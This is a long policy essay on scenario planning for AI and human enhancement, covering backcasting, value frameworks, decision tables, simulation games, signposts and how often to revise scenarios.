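Suppose governments want a 2050 in which nobody needs a brain implant to keep a job. Working backwards, they might need laws by 2040 that stop employers from demanding implants. Countries would hesitate to pass such laws if their rivals didn't, so they would need a treaty by 2036, and negotiators would need reliable figures on who uses implants by about 2032. If forecasters then estimated that cheap implants would reach the market in 2033, the planners would know that the treaty would come too late. An exploratory scenario, which would work forward from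 the implants, might never have shown the need for a treaty.

Reviewing the method in *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) acknowledge that it can easily become wishful thinking and warn that people's wishes for the future may carry over problematic assumptions from the present. Guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends exploring a range of possible futures before choosing a desired one, so that the choice does not merely extend the present. A more basic problem for an international body is that Robinson's procedure does not specify who sets the goals, and some of the governments that would have to agree on them want to speed up AI while others want to restrain it.

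The body could work back from agreed principles instead of a finished picture of the future. Saglietti and colleagues describe energy projects in which participants agree on an end, such as no carbon emissions from fossil fuels, and take care not to confuse it with a means, such as switching from oil to biofuels. The body could do the same with the principle that nobody has to accept enhancement, which a country could satisfy through labour law, generous pensions or a ban. Principles broad enough for everyone to sign may rule nothing out. To test this, the body could ask each government to name one scenario in the current set that the principle excludes. If the answers differed widely, the governments would have agreed only on the wording.

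### Several desirable futures at once

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, needed a way to describe good futures for nature even though its members value nature for different reasons. *The Nature Futures Framework* (2023), which IPBES developed from consultations that began in 2016, groups these reasons into three perspectives. In "nature for nature", wild species and ecosystems matter for their own sake. In "nature for society", they matter because people get food, clean water and other benefits from them. In "nature as culture", or "one with nature", they matter because landscapes, traditions and faiths have shaped one another.

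The three perspectives form the corners of a triangle, and any point inside is a mixture of them. A group that uses the framework goes through roughly these steps:

1. It agrees on its goals and on who should take part.
2. It sets features that every scenario must share, drawn from global goals such as halting the loss of biodiversity and ending hunger.
3. It places each scenario somewhere in the triangle and adds the features that suit that place. A scenario near the "nature for nature" corner might have large areas without people, while one near "nature as culture" might have herders on the same land.
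4. It scores the present state of the area on all three perspectives and looks for paths that raise one or more of the scores.

Scenarios inside the triangle count as desirable and those outside it as undesirable. IPBES does not prefer any position inside it, because values differ between cultures and places.

This tolerance is also the easiest part of the framework to criticise, since accepting every point in the triangle doesn't help a government that has to choose one. If a valley can hold either a nature reserve or grazing land, the herders and the conservationists both have a desirable future and still disagree. IPBES admits that raising one score may lower another, and that the three perspectives may not capture every view of the world. The framework's best defence is that it narrows the dispute. Everyone in the valley has already rejected the future in which a mine destroys both options,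 and the remaining dispute can be settled differently in different valleys.

Local answers are harder to find for AI, because one country's powerful system can affect all the others. The framework would still suit questions that countries can settle separately, including much of cognitive enhancement. A body could draw a similar triangle with one corner for futures that keep human life much as it is, one for futures that expand what minds can do, and one for futures that put equal shares first. The triangle could include both a country that bans enhancement and one that offers it free to all. It would probably exclude a world in which only the rich could buy enhancement, because that would disappoint supporters of at least two of the three corners.

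The 2023 guidance on the framework contained no finished global scenarios. IPBES expected researchers to develop them over the following years, so there is little evidence yet about whether governments will use them.

### A good place to stop on the way

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, would aim for what he calls viatopia rather than choose a final future. *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. He prefers it to utopian planning because later generations have usually found earlier utopias appalling, and to solving the most urgent problems one by one because that gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

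The idea generalises the "long reflection", which MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. In a long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to work out what kind of future is best. MacAskill now thinks superintelligent AI could speed up the thinking so much that the reflection might not have to be long.

To work out what a viatopia needs, MacAskill takes the political philosopher John Rawls's question of what rational people would want whatever else they wanted, and asks it about societies. His provisional answer includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win.

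His precise definition is less cautious than this list. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), in the version he posted on a discussion forum, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 50 percent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50 percent chance of extinction would just qualify. Few governments would consider that a good stopping point, so a scenario body should use the list and keep a separate guardrail against extinction.

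In comments on the forum version, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia, and noted that the essay did not mention concentrated power. Wei Dai, also commenting there, doubted that a society could let better arguments win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. MacAskill's essay offers an answer to Mathers's first point by comparing society to lost travellers, who know they should climb to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up. The comparison is limited because travellers have climbed hills before, while no society has lived through a transition to superintelligence. Still, people have plenty of experience of war, poverty and dictatorship, so a list meant mainly to keep a society away from those would rest on firmer evidence than a design for the perfect society.

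Mathers's second objection is easy to meet by adding a condition, as other writers have done. Charbel Raphael, replying to the same idea, suggested that organisations building superintelligence should sign three principles: preserving options, distributing power and keeping changes reversible.

Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for shared aims without asking people to agree on a list. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight each person gives to an aim, whatever weight it had before. They call this a "vector field" because each starting point gets an arrow showing which way to move.

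Bostrom and colleagues' argument for sharing the benefits of AI shows how this works. A village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk if somebody built a dangerous superintelligence, so anyone who cares about fairness has a new reason to give her part of the gains. Sharing would also become cheaper. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A socialist and a libertarian would still disagree about how much to redistribute, but both would have reason to support more than they do now, unless the libertarian gives no weight to fairness or generosity.

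### Three futures and four tests

Three futures from Daniel Faggella's Emerj essay on goals for strong AI would be useful for testing the criteria: a global ban on brain enhancement combined with limits on AI, a world divided between enhanced and unenhanced people, and a world in which superintelligent AI does most economic work.

The approaches above suggest four tests:

- Reversibility: if most people regretted this future after 20 years, could they undo it peacefully?
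- Survival: is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse very low?
- Spread of power: could people stop any single group from imposing its will on everyone else?
- Room for later choice: would people have the freedom, knowledge and means to choose among several further futures?

| Test | Global ban | Enhanced and unenhanced | AI does most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Good, because governments can repeal a ban | Bad, especially if parents pass enhancements on | Doubtful, because people would lose the skills to take over again |
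| Survival | Good for AI risks, if the ban holds everywhere | Doubtful, because the two groups may fight | Depends on whether people can control the AI |
| Spread of power | Depends on who enforces the ban | Bad | Depends on who owns the AI |
| Room for later choice | Mixed, because future generations keep their options but nobody may choose enhancement now | Good for the enhanced, bad for others | Good if everyone shares the wealth |

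The test results are most consistent for the divided world, which fails two tests and clearly passes none. The two failures reinforce each other, since the unenhanced could hardly undo the division against the wishes of people who outthink them. A government that cared only about reversibility and one that cared only about the spread of power would both reject this future, without having to agree on why inequality is bad.

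For the ban, survival conflicts with the spread of power. A ban protects people from dangerous AI only if no one breaks it, and some authority would have to watch every serious laboratory on Earth to make sure. Bostrom and colleagues accept that preventing a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power. A looser ban would leave power more widely spread, but a secret project could defeat it.

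A future in which AI does most of the work would do well on room for later choice but badly on reversibility. Shared wealth and free time would let people study, argue and experiment more than any previous generation. But within a few decades hardly anyone would know how to run a power grid or a hospital without AI, so people could not go back to doing that work themselves.

Several entries in the table begin with "depends" because Faggella gives each future only a sentence. He thinks all of his positive visions could turn into dystopias, and the tests show which missing details would determine whether they do. Scenario writers could therefore split the third future into one version in which the public owns a large share of the AI and one in which a single company does. They could split the ban into one that national inspectors enforce by checking on one another and one that a world agency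 enforces alone. These splits would improve the scenarios as well as sort them, much as the paired endings in the European set do.

If governments then treated survival and the spread of power as minimum requirements, they would discard the divided world and the two versions that concentrate power. That would leave the mutually inspected ban and the publicly owned AI economy, provided experts thought the risk to survival low enough in each. Adding up scores would be a mistake, because three good scores could offset a bad one on survival. The final choice between these two very different worlds would still need negotiation or a vote, but neither would be one that most voters found intolerable.

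The choice of tests also affects the result. Bostrom and colleagues include fast progress among their aims because superintelligence might cure ageing soon after it arrived, and people who care about their own lives or their parents' would want to live long enough to benefit. A test of whether people alive today would benefit in time would rank the ban last and probably the AI economy first. All four tests in the table favour caution to some degree. A body should let each group of members propose a test and publish the results with and without it, to show which tests change the order.

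### Good by one view and terrible by another

Another of Faggella's futures is much harder to sort. In it, a conscious, superintelligent AI spreads through the galaxy, experiences almost unlimited bliss and turns whole planets into computers. He notes that this may be among the best outcomes for a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, no matter whose it is. Most other people would see it as the end of everything they love. The survival test can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whose survival counts.

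Growing wealth can soften some moral conflicts. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society she allows factory farming, but in a rich enough one she ends it, because people would barely notice the loss. Space can help too. MacAskill cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal for many communities, each living by its own ideals, which people may leave but which may not impose those ideals on others.

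Neither remedy works when one side wants something that the other thinks nobody should ever do. People who consider it wrong to create conscious machines gain nothing from a richer galaxy full of them. A scenario body can at least separate conflicts that communities can resolve by following different rules from those that need a common rule. Communities with opposite rules on memory-improving drugs could probably live side by side, so governments needn't agree on the drugs. But one community can't build a superintelligence that might take over the planet while another has a guarantee that nobody will. A sensible interim rule for such questions is to delay any step that people couldn't reverse, while recognising that the delay burdens the side that favours the step.

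### When values change on the way

Enhancement and persuasive AI could change what people want as well as what they can do. In the divided world, the enhanced might come to regard the division as natural, and AI companions might persuade the others to accept it. A survey in 2060 that found nearly everyone content would be poor evidence that the future had been a good choice. But governments can't simply hold on to the values of 2026 either, because many earlier moral certainties now look shameful.

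A fairer test would be whether people could hear the arguments against the change, refuse it without losing their livelihood, and meet others who had chosen differently. By this test, a country whose citizens slowly came to accept enhancement after open debate would do better than one where employers required it and everyone got used to it, even if opinion surveys ended up identical. Wei Dai's objection still applies, because people may disagree about whether a debate was open or merely looked open. Scenario writers can make the problem visible by reporting how today's public judges each future and how the people living in it probably would. Where the two judgments differ sharply, the story should explain what changed people's minds.

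### Tests that favour the present order

Bostrom and colleagues suggest continuity as an aim, meaning that the transition should not greatly concentrate wealth and power or reshuffle who holds them. They argue for it partly from self-interest, since anyone who expects to lose from upheaval has reason to want less of it. They also observe that, disruption aside, people who start out poor could expect to gain from a random reshuffle. Continuity therefore has much more to offer the rich than the poor.

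A reversibility test has a milder form of the same bias. It penalises changes people can't undo and so treats the starting point as safe, although the present may also be doing irreversible harm. Each year of delay in curing malaria, for example, means hundreds of thousands more deaths.

The staff can limit the bias by adding the present as a fourth column in the table. The present would not score well, because nine countries have nuclear weapons, one country has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, hundreds of millions of people are too poor to have much choice in their lives, and nobody can withdraw an open AI model once people have downloaded it. Governments that benefit from the present order will dislike this column, so the rule that they may object to a scenario but not amend it should also cover the column.

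## Using and revising the scenarios

Even when governments know which futures they want, officials have to choose policies without knowing which future they will get. A ministry can start by assessing how each policy it is considering would fare in every scenario. It then needs a way to tell which scenario is coming true, and a new set of scenarios before the old one becomes outdated.

### Testing policies against four scenarios

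Suppose a government is choosing among three AI policies. It could wait, adding no rules or spending until the evidence is clearer. It could prepare early by hiring people who can test AI systems, drafting laws for later use and requiring companies to report serious incidents. Or it could impose emergency controls now, such as a cap on the size of training runs. Its officials score each policy from 0 to 10 under each of the OECD's four scenarios, which differ in how fast AI improves up to 2030. The scores below are invented.

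| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 (0) | 7 (0) | 3 (4) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Prepare early | 5 (3) | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| Emergency controls | 1 (7) | 3 (4) | 6 (1) | 9 (0) | 7 |

The number in brackets is the regret, meaning how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that scenario. If AI accelerates, emergency controls score 9 and waiting scores 0, so waiting has a regret of 9. If AI stalls, emergency controls hold back a useful industry unnecessarily and have a regret of 7. The regret for early preparation is never more than 3. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is early preparation. Officials can apply this rule without agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

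Preparation would still have the smallest regret after fairly large changes in the scores. It would lose to emergency controls if its score under acceleration fell from 6 to below 2, perhaps because officials decided that draft laws would be useless against AI that improved within months. Emergency controls would also win if they turned out to be much cheaper than officials had thought, scoring above 5 if AI stalls and above 4 if it slows.

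Probabilities change which policy does best on average only at the extremes. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, emergency controls do better than preparation once the chance of acceleration passes about 47 percent. Waiting does best once the two slower scenarios have a combined chance above about 71 percent, assuming an even split within each pair. The range between these thresholds is wide, so two ministers who put the chance of acceleration at 10 percent and 40 percent could both support preparation.

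The ten-point scale is the part most likely to mislead, because it makes losing control of AI look only a few points worse than a ruined industry. A government should therefore first discard any policy that leaves an intolerable chance of catastrophe in any scenario, and then compare regrets among the rest.

Ministries should also fill in the table separately before comparing scores. A finance ministry might give emergency controls a score of 1 for the scenario in which AI stalls, while an interior ministry gives them a 5. Meetings should spend more time on that disagreement than on the final ranking.

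### Playing the scenarios out

A table like this one doesn't account for how people outside the government might act. The score of 9 for emergency controls, for example, is based on assuming that other countries won't take advantage of them. In simulation games, people play those outside roles and can act against the government's interests.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played for almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Every team picks two policy actions and divides up its research effort without seeing the others' choices, and teams may keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results,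 often by rolling dice. Most games end when someone builds AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Government teams usually reacted late. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when company teams were close to automating most work. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, and even then at least one party usually cheated. Facilitators offered almost every winning team the choice of delaying its system because of safety concerns. None took it, although many players worked on AI safety or were training to. The games that went well tended to involve early cooperation between governments, or a pause before anyone reached the last stage.

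These results could change the scores in the table. For example, if officials decide that other countries would cheat and cut the score for emergency controls under acceleration from 9 to 5, preparation scores higher than emergency controls in all four scenarios. There is then no reason to choose emergency controls unless a treaty with inspections comes first.

The sessions are much weaker evidence about the real world. The designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so part of the finding about slow governments was built into the game. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves, compared notes over the years and then wrote the paper. They have written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They found the Chinese teams more consistent than the American ones, but 21 sessions were in Britain and only one was in Asia, in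 Singapore, so this mostly shows how Western players imagine China. The facilitators also had the impression that players changed their minds a good deal, but left a proper study of that, using surveys and interviews, for a later paper.

In 2019 and 2020 the game's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to unsettle the players. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates. A scenario team could always include one scenario in which AI advances faster than any of its members thinks likely. If the team also runs games, it should recruit players in Beijing, Delhi and Nairobi, and have Chinese and American officials play each other's governments.

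### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Scenario planning is more than 70 years old, but it has had few proper tests. Most of the experiments used students, and the results are mixed.

In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave ranges that they were fairly sure would contain an uncertain figure, and they gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that a scenario exercise made management students less likely to change a decision because of how it was worded. That is encouraging for a body that will have to show people unfamiliar futures, though results from a classroom may not carry over to a cabinet.

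In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described asking specialists to think through many possible futures for a country, such as Quebec leaving Canada. Each future seemed more likely once they had imagined it in detail, and the probabilities they gave added up to far more than 100 percent. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters. A scenario body can at least avoid making this worse by collecting forecasts before the forecasters read its scenarios.

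Scenario exercises can also fail. In 2002, Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described one they had run for a company's senior managers, who responded to the threatening futures that emerged by putting off decisions, passing responsibility to others and defending their existing strategy. Ministers who read about AI escaping human control could easily do the same, so each alarming scenario should probably come with at least one step that the reader has the power to take.

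Studies of whole organisations report better results but provide weaker evidence. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum followed 83 firms and found in 2018 that those best prepared for the future in 2008 were a third more profitable than average seven years later. But well-run firms may be good at both planning and making money, and the study measured foresight work in general rather than scenario planning specifically.

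Nobody seems to have tested whether scenarios improve government decisions over several years. At most, the evidence shows that scenarios make people less sure of themselves and sometimes too credulous.

The new body could run a better test itself at little cost. If 20 ministries wanted help, its staff could draw lots to decide which ten to help first. A year later, outside reviewers who didn't know which ministries had received help could test all 20 plans against the same unexpected event and judge how well each would work. If the first ten ministries' plans were no better, the body should publish that too.

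### Signposts and triggers

Early preparation is useful only if a government knows when to stop preparing and act. To know this, it needs signposts, which are observable events or measurements that show which scenario the world is moving towards. A trigger links a signpost to an action in advance, so that officials don't wait until the signpost appears to discuss what it means.

One reason to write triggers down early is that people get used to rapid progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, observe that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier soon become footnotes in product updates. A minister who adjusts to each step may never feel that a line has been crossed. A written trigger with a date and a number gives the minister a fixed standard to check against.

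Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should rethink any assumption that powerful AI is far away once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or once it does more than half of AI research. They also want different kinds of policy to depend on different evidence. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do and whether this changes the balance between, for example, hackers and defenders. Help for workers can wait for signs in the labour market, and research funding needs no trigger.

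The table below builds on these ideas. The first two thresholds are theirs, and the rest, including all the actions, are illustrations.

| Signpost | Trigger | Action agreed in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects AI can complete alone | Several weeks of skilled work | Governments meet within 60 days | Covers only work that is easy to check |
| Share of AI research that AI does | More than half at a leading company | Ministries retest their plans against the fastest scenario | Companies hold the evidence |
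| Clerical vacancies | A fall of a fifth in one year | Money moves from long courses to income support | A recession could cause the same fall |
| Pace of AI progress | A year with almost no improvement | Emergency rules lapse unless governments renew them | Companies might hide progress |

Triggers for loosening controls matter because plans usually include only triggers for tightening them. Governments and companies would accept emergency rules more readily if the same document set out how the rules would end.

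The idea for the meeting in the first row comes from the hackathon's World Convention on Transformative AI, which countries would promise in advance to attend. The promise is easiest to get while nobody knows who will be ahead when the milestone arrives. It also means no single government has to call the meeting and risk looking panicked or seeming to want to slow down a rival.

Governments would still disagree over whether AI had passed a milestone. A government that disputed the scenario team's announcement could publish its objection but not delay the conference. False alarms are a more serious danger, because if ministers travel to a conference over a milestone that turns out to be a measurement error, fewer will attend the next one.

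Measurement errors are quite likely. For example, in February 2026 METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. At the latest pace of progress, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. METR (2026) had already enlarged the test in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours.

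Trends are more reliable than single readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that error equals a little over four months of progress. A trigger that fires four months early or late is still useful, provided the agreed action allows for that error.

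The research signpost has a different problem, because outsiders depend on the companies for information. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove any non-public information from what was published, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A scenario body should insist on the same right before it accepts any confidential briefing. Even with full access, METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may be impossible to judge exactly whether a threshold of "more than half" has been met.

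Signposts can also go out of date, so tracking several imperfect ones is safer than relying on one good one. The European scenarios estimated the size of the largest training run in each future. But Bengio and colleagues report that the big gains in AI reasoning during 2025 came largely without larger training runs. An official who watched only the size of the runs would have missed them.

### How a scenario ages

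In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, which rests on evidence up to October 2025, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours about 50% of the time, and that this maximum task length was doubling every 3.6 months.

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours. Reaching that length would take about 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months. By this estimate, AI would do month-long software tasks in September 2027, nearly three years earlier than in the scenario.

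That comparison is too simple because it ignores how long a working month is and how reliable the AI must be. The 24 days that Hobbs and colleagues give for software are 576 hours of labour, which is more than a month of full-time work. Their figure also allows AI to fail half the time, but they describe AI in 2030 as completing such tasks "with high reliability". In 2025 the best model could do 137-minute tasks half the time but only 26-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, so the stricter standard cut the length to about a fifth. The table assumes that this ratio still holds, and it also shows what happens if progress slows to the seven-month doubling time that the OECD assumed.

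| Software task and success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, 50 percent | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 576 hours, 50 percent | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 167 hours, 80 percent | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 576 hours, 80 percent | December 2028 | November 2030 |

The OECD's date is the middle of 2030. Seven of the eight estimates come before it, most of them by more than a year.

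This doesn't mean that Progress Continues will arrive early, because software is only one part of the scenario. Progress has also been uneven. In the OECD's own figures, task lengths doubled every two and a half months for science questions and every 20 months for self-driving cars. Work that needs judgement also lags. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

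The dates in the table also describe success in tests. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend. Ordinary offices may therefore see the same abilities later than the table's dates.

A scenario team could handle all this without starting again by moving the software figures forward about two years, leaving the robotics figures unchanged, and explaining why the two differ. The OECD already has a variant, Digital-Only AI, in which machines do long computer tasks but remain clumsy in the physical world. The evidence from 2026 fits that variant better than the main scenario.

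### How often to revise

By November 2026 the OECD's fastest rule gave a software task length of about 12 hours, less than half the length METR reported, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Existing bodies revise on very different schedules.

| Body | Full revision | Quicker updates |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Every year | Two in autumn 2025 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Every year, with the first comprehensive report due in 2027 | Short briefs, such as the one in September 2026 on the Hugging Face break-in |
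| British government's AI scenarios | 2023, then 2026 | None as a full set |
| Climate researchers' shared pathways | 2017, with a review from 2026 to 2030 | Updates to the data |

The updates to the International AI Safety Report had to cover rapid progress. Bengio and colleagues write that between January and autumn 2025, the best systems went from answering about 5 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts in over 100 fields, to about 25 percent. The updates kept the main report's expert input, so working faster didn't require different people. The UN panel's brief on the break-in also came out within weeks, which suggests that a panel of 40 scientists can work quickly on a narrow subject.

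Climate researchers take much longer to revise their scenarios, and they have less need for speed. Their first two sets came out in 1990 and 1992, but the last two came out 17 years apart. Their own review, the Scenario Evolution Process, will run until 2030, and they haven't yet decided whether the pathways need a small update or a complete redesign. A review of that length would be too slow to be useful for AI, since a team that began one in 2026 would finish at about the time its 2030 scenarios expired.

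The climate reviewers' questions are also useful for AI. They are asking whether a society should be able to switch pathways in response to a crisis, which the OECD's scenarios don't allow either. They are also considering how to include shocks such as pandemics and wars, and whether worlds without any climate policy have become too unrealistic to serve as a baseline. Volunteers launched the review, and it urgently needs funds for coordination and for travel by researchers from poorer countries. The founder of an AI scenario body should include the cost of revision in the first budget, because donors would rather pay for something new.

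An AI body could revise its signpost readings, stories and framework on different schedules. The staff would publish new readings every three months without needing approval. The writers would rewrite the stories once a year, or sooner if a reading stayed outside the range of every scenario for two quarters in a row. The two-quarter rule would keep one noisy measurement from triggering a rewrite. The framework, meaning the list of critical uncertainties, could last three years, as the British one did, and governments could propose changes to it at each review.

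Frequent revision makes more work for the people who use the scenarios. A ministry that has just tested its budget against one set will not want to repeat the test a few months later. It could limit the work by retesting only the policies that narrowly beat the alternatives last time, or those whose score depended on a figure that has since changed. The body should number each edition and keep the old ones online, so that officials can see which set a plan was tested against.

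If governments publish a response to each new set of scenarios, the response should list the plans they changed because of that set. A few empty lists would be normal. If every list were empty for two years, the staff would know that nobody was using the scenarios.
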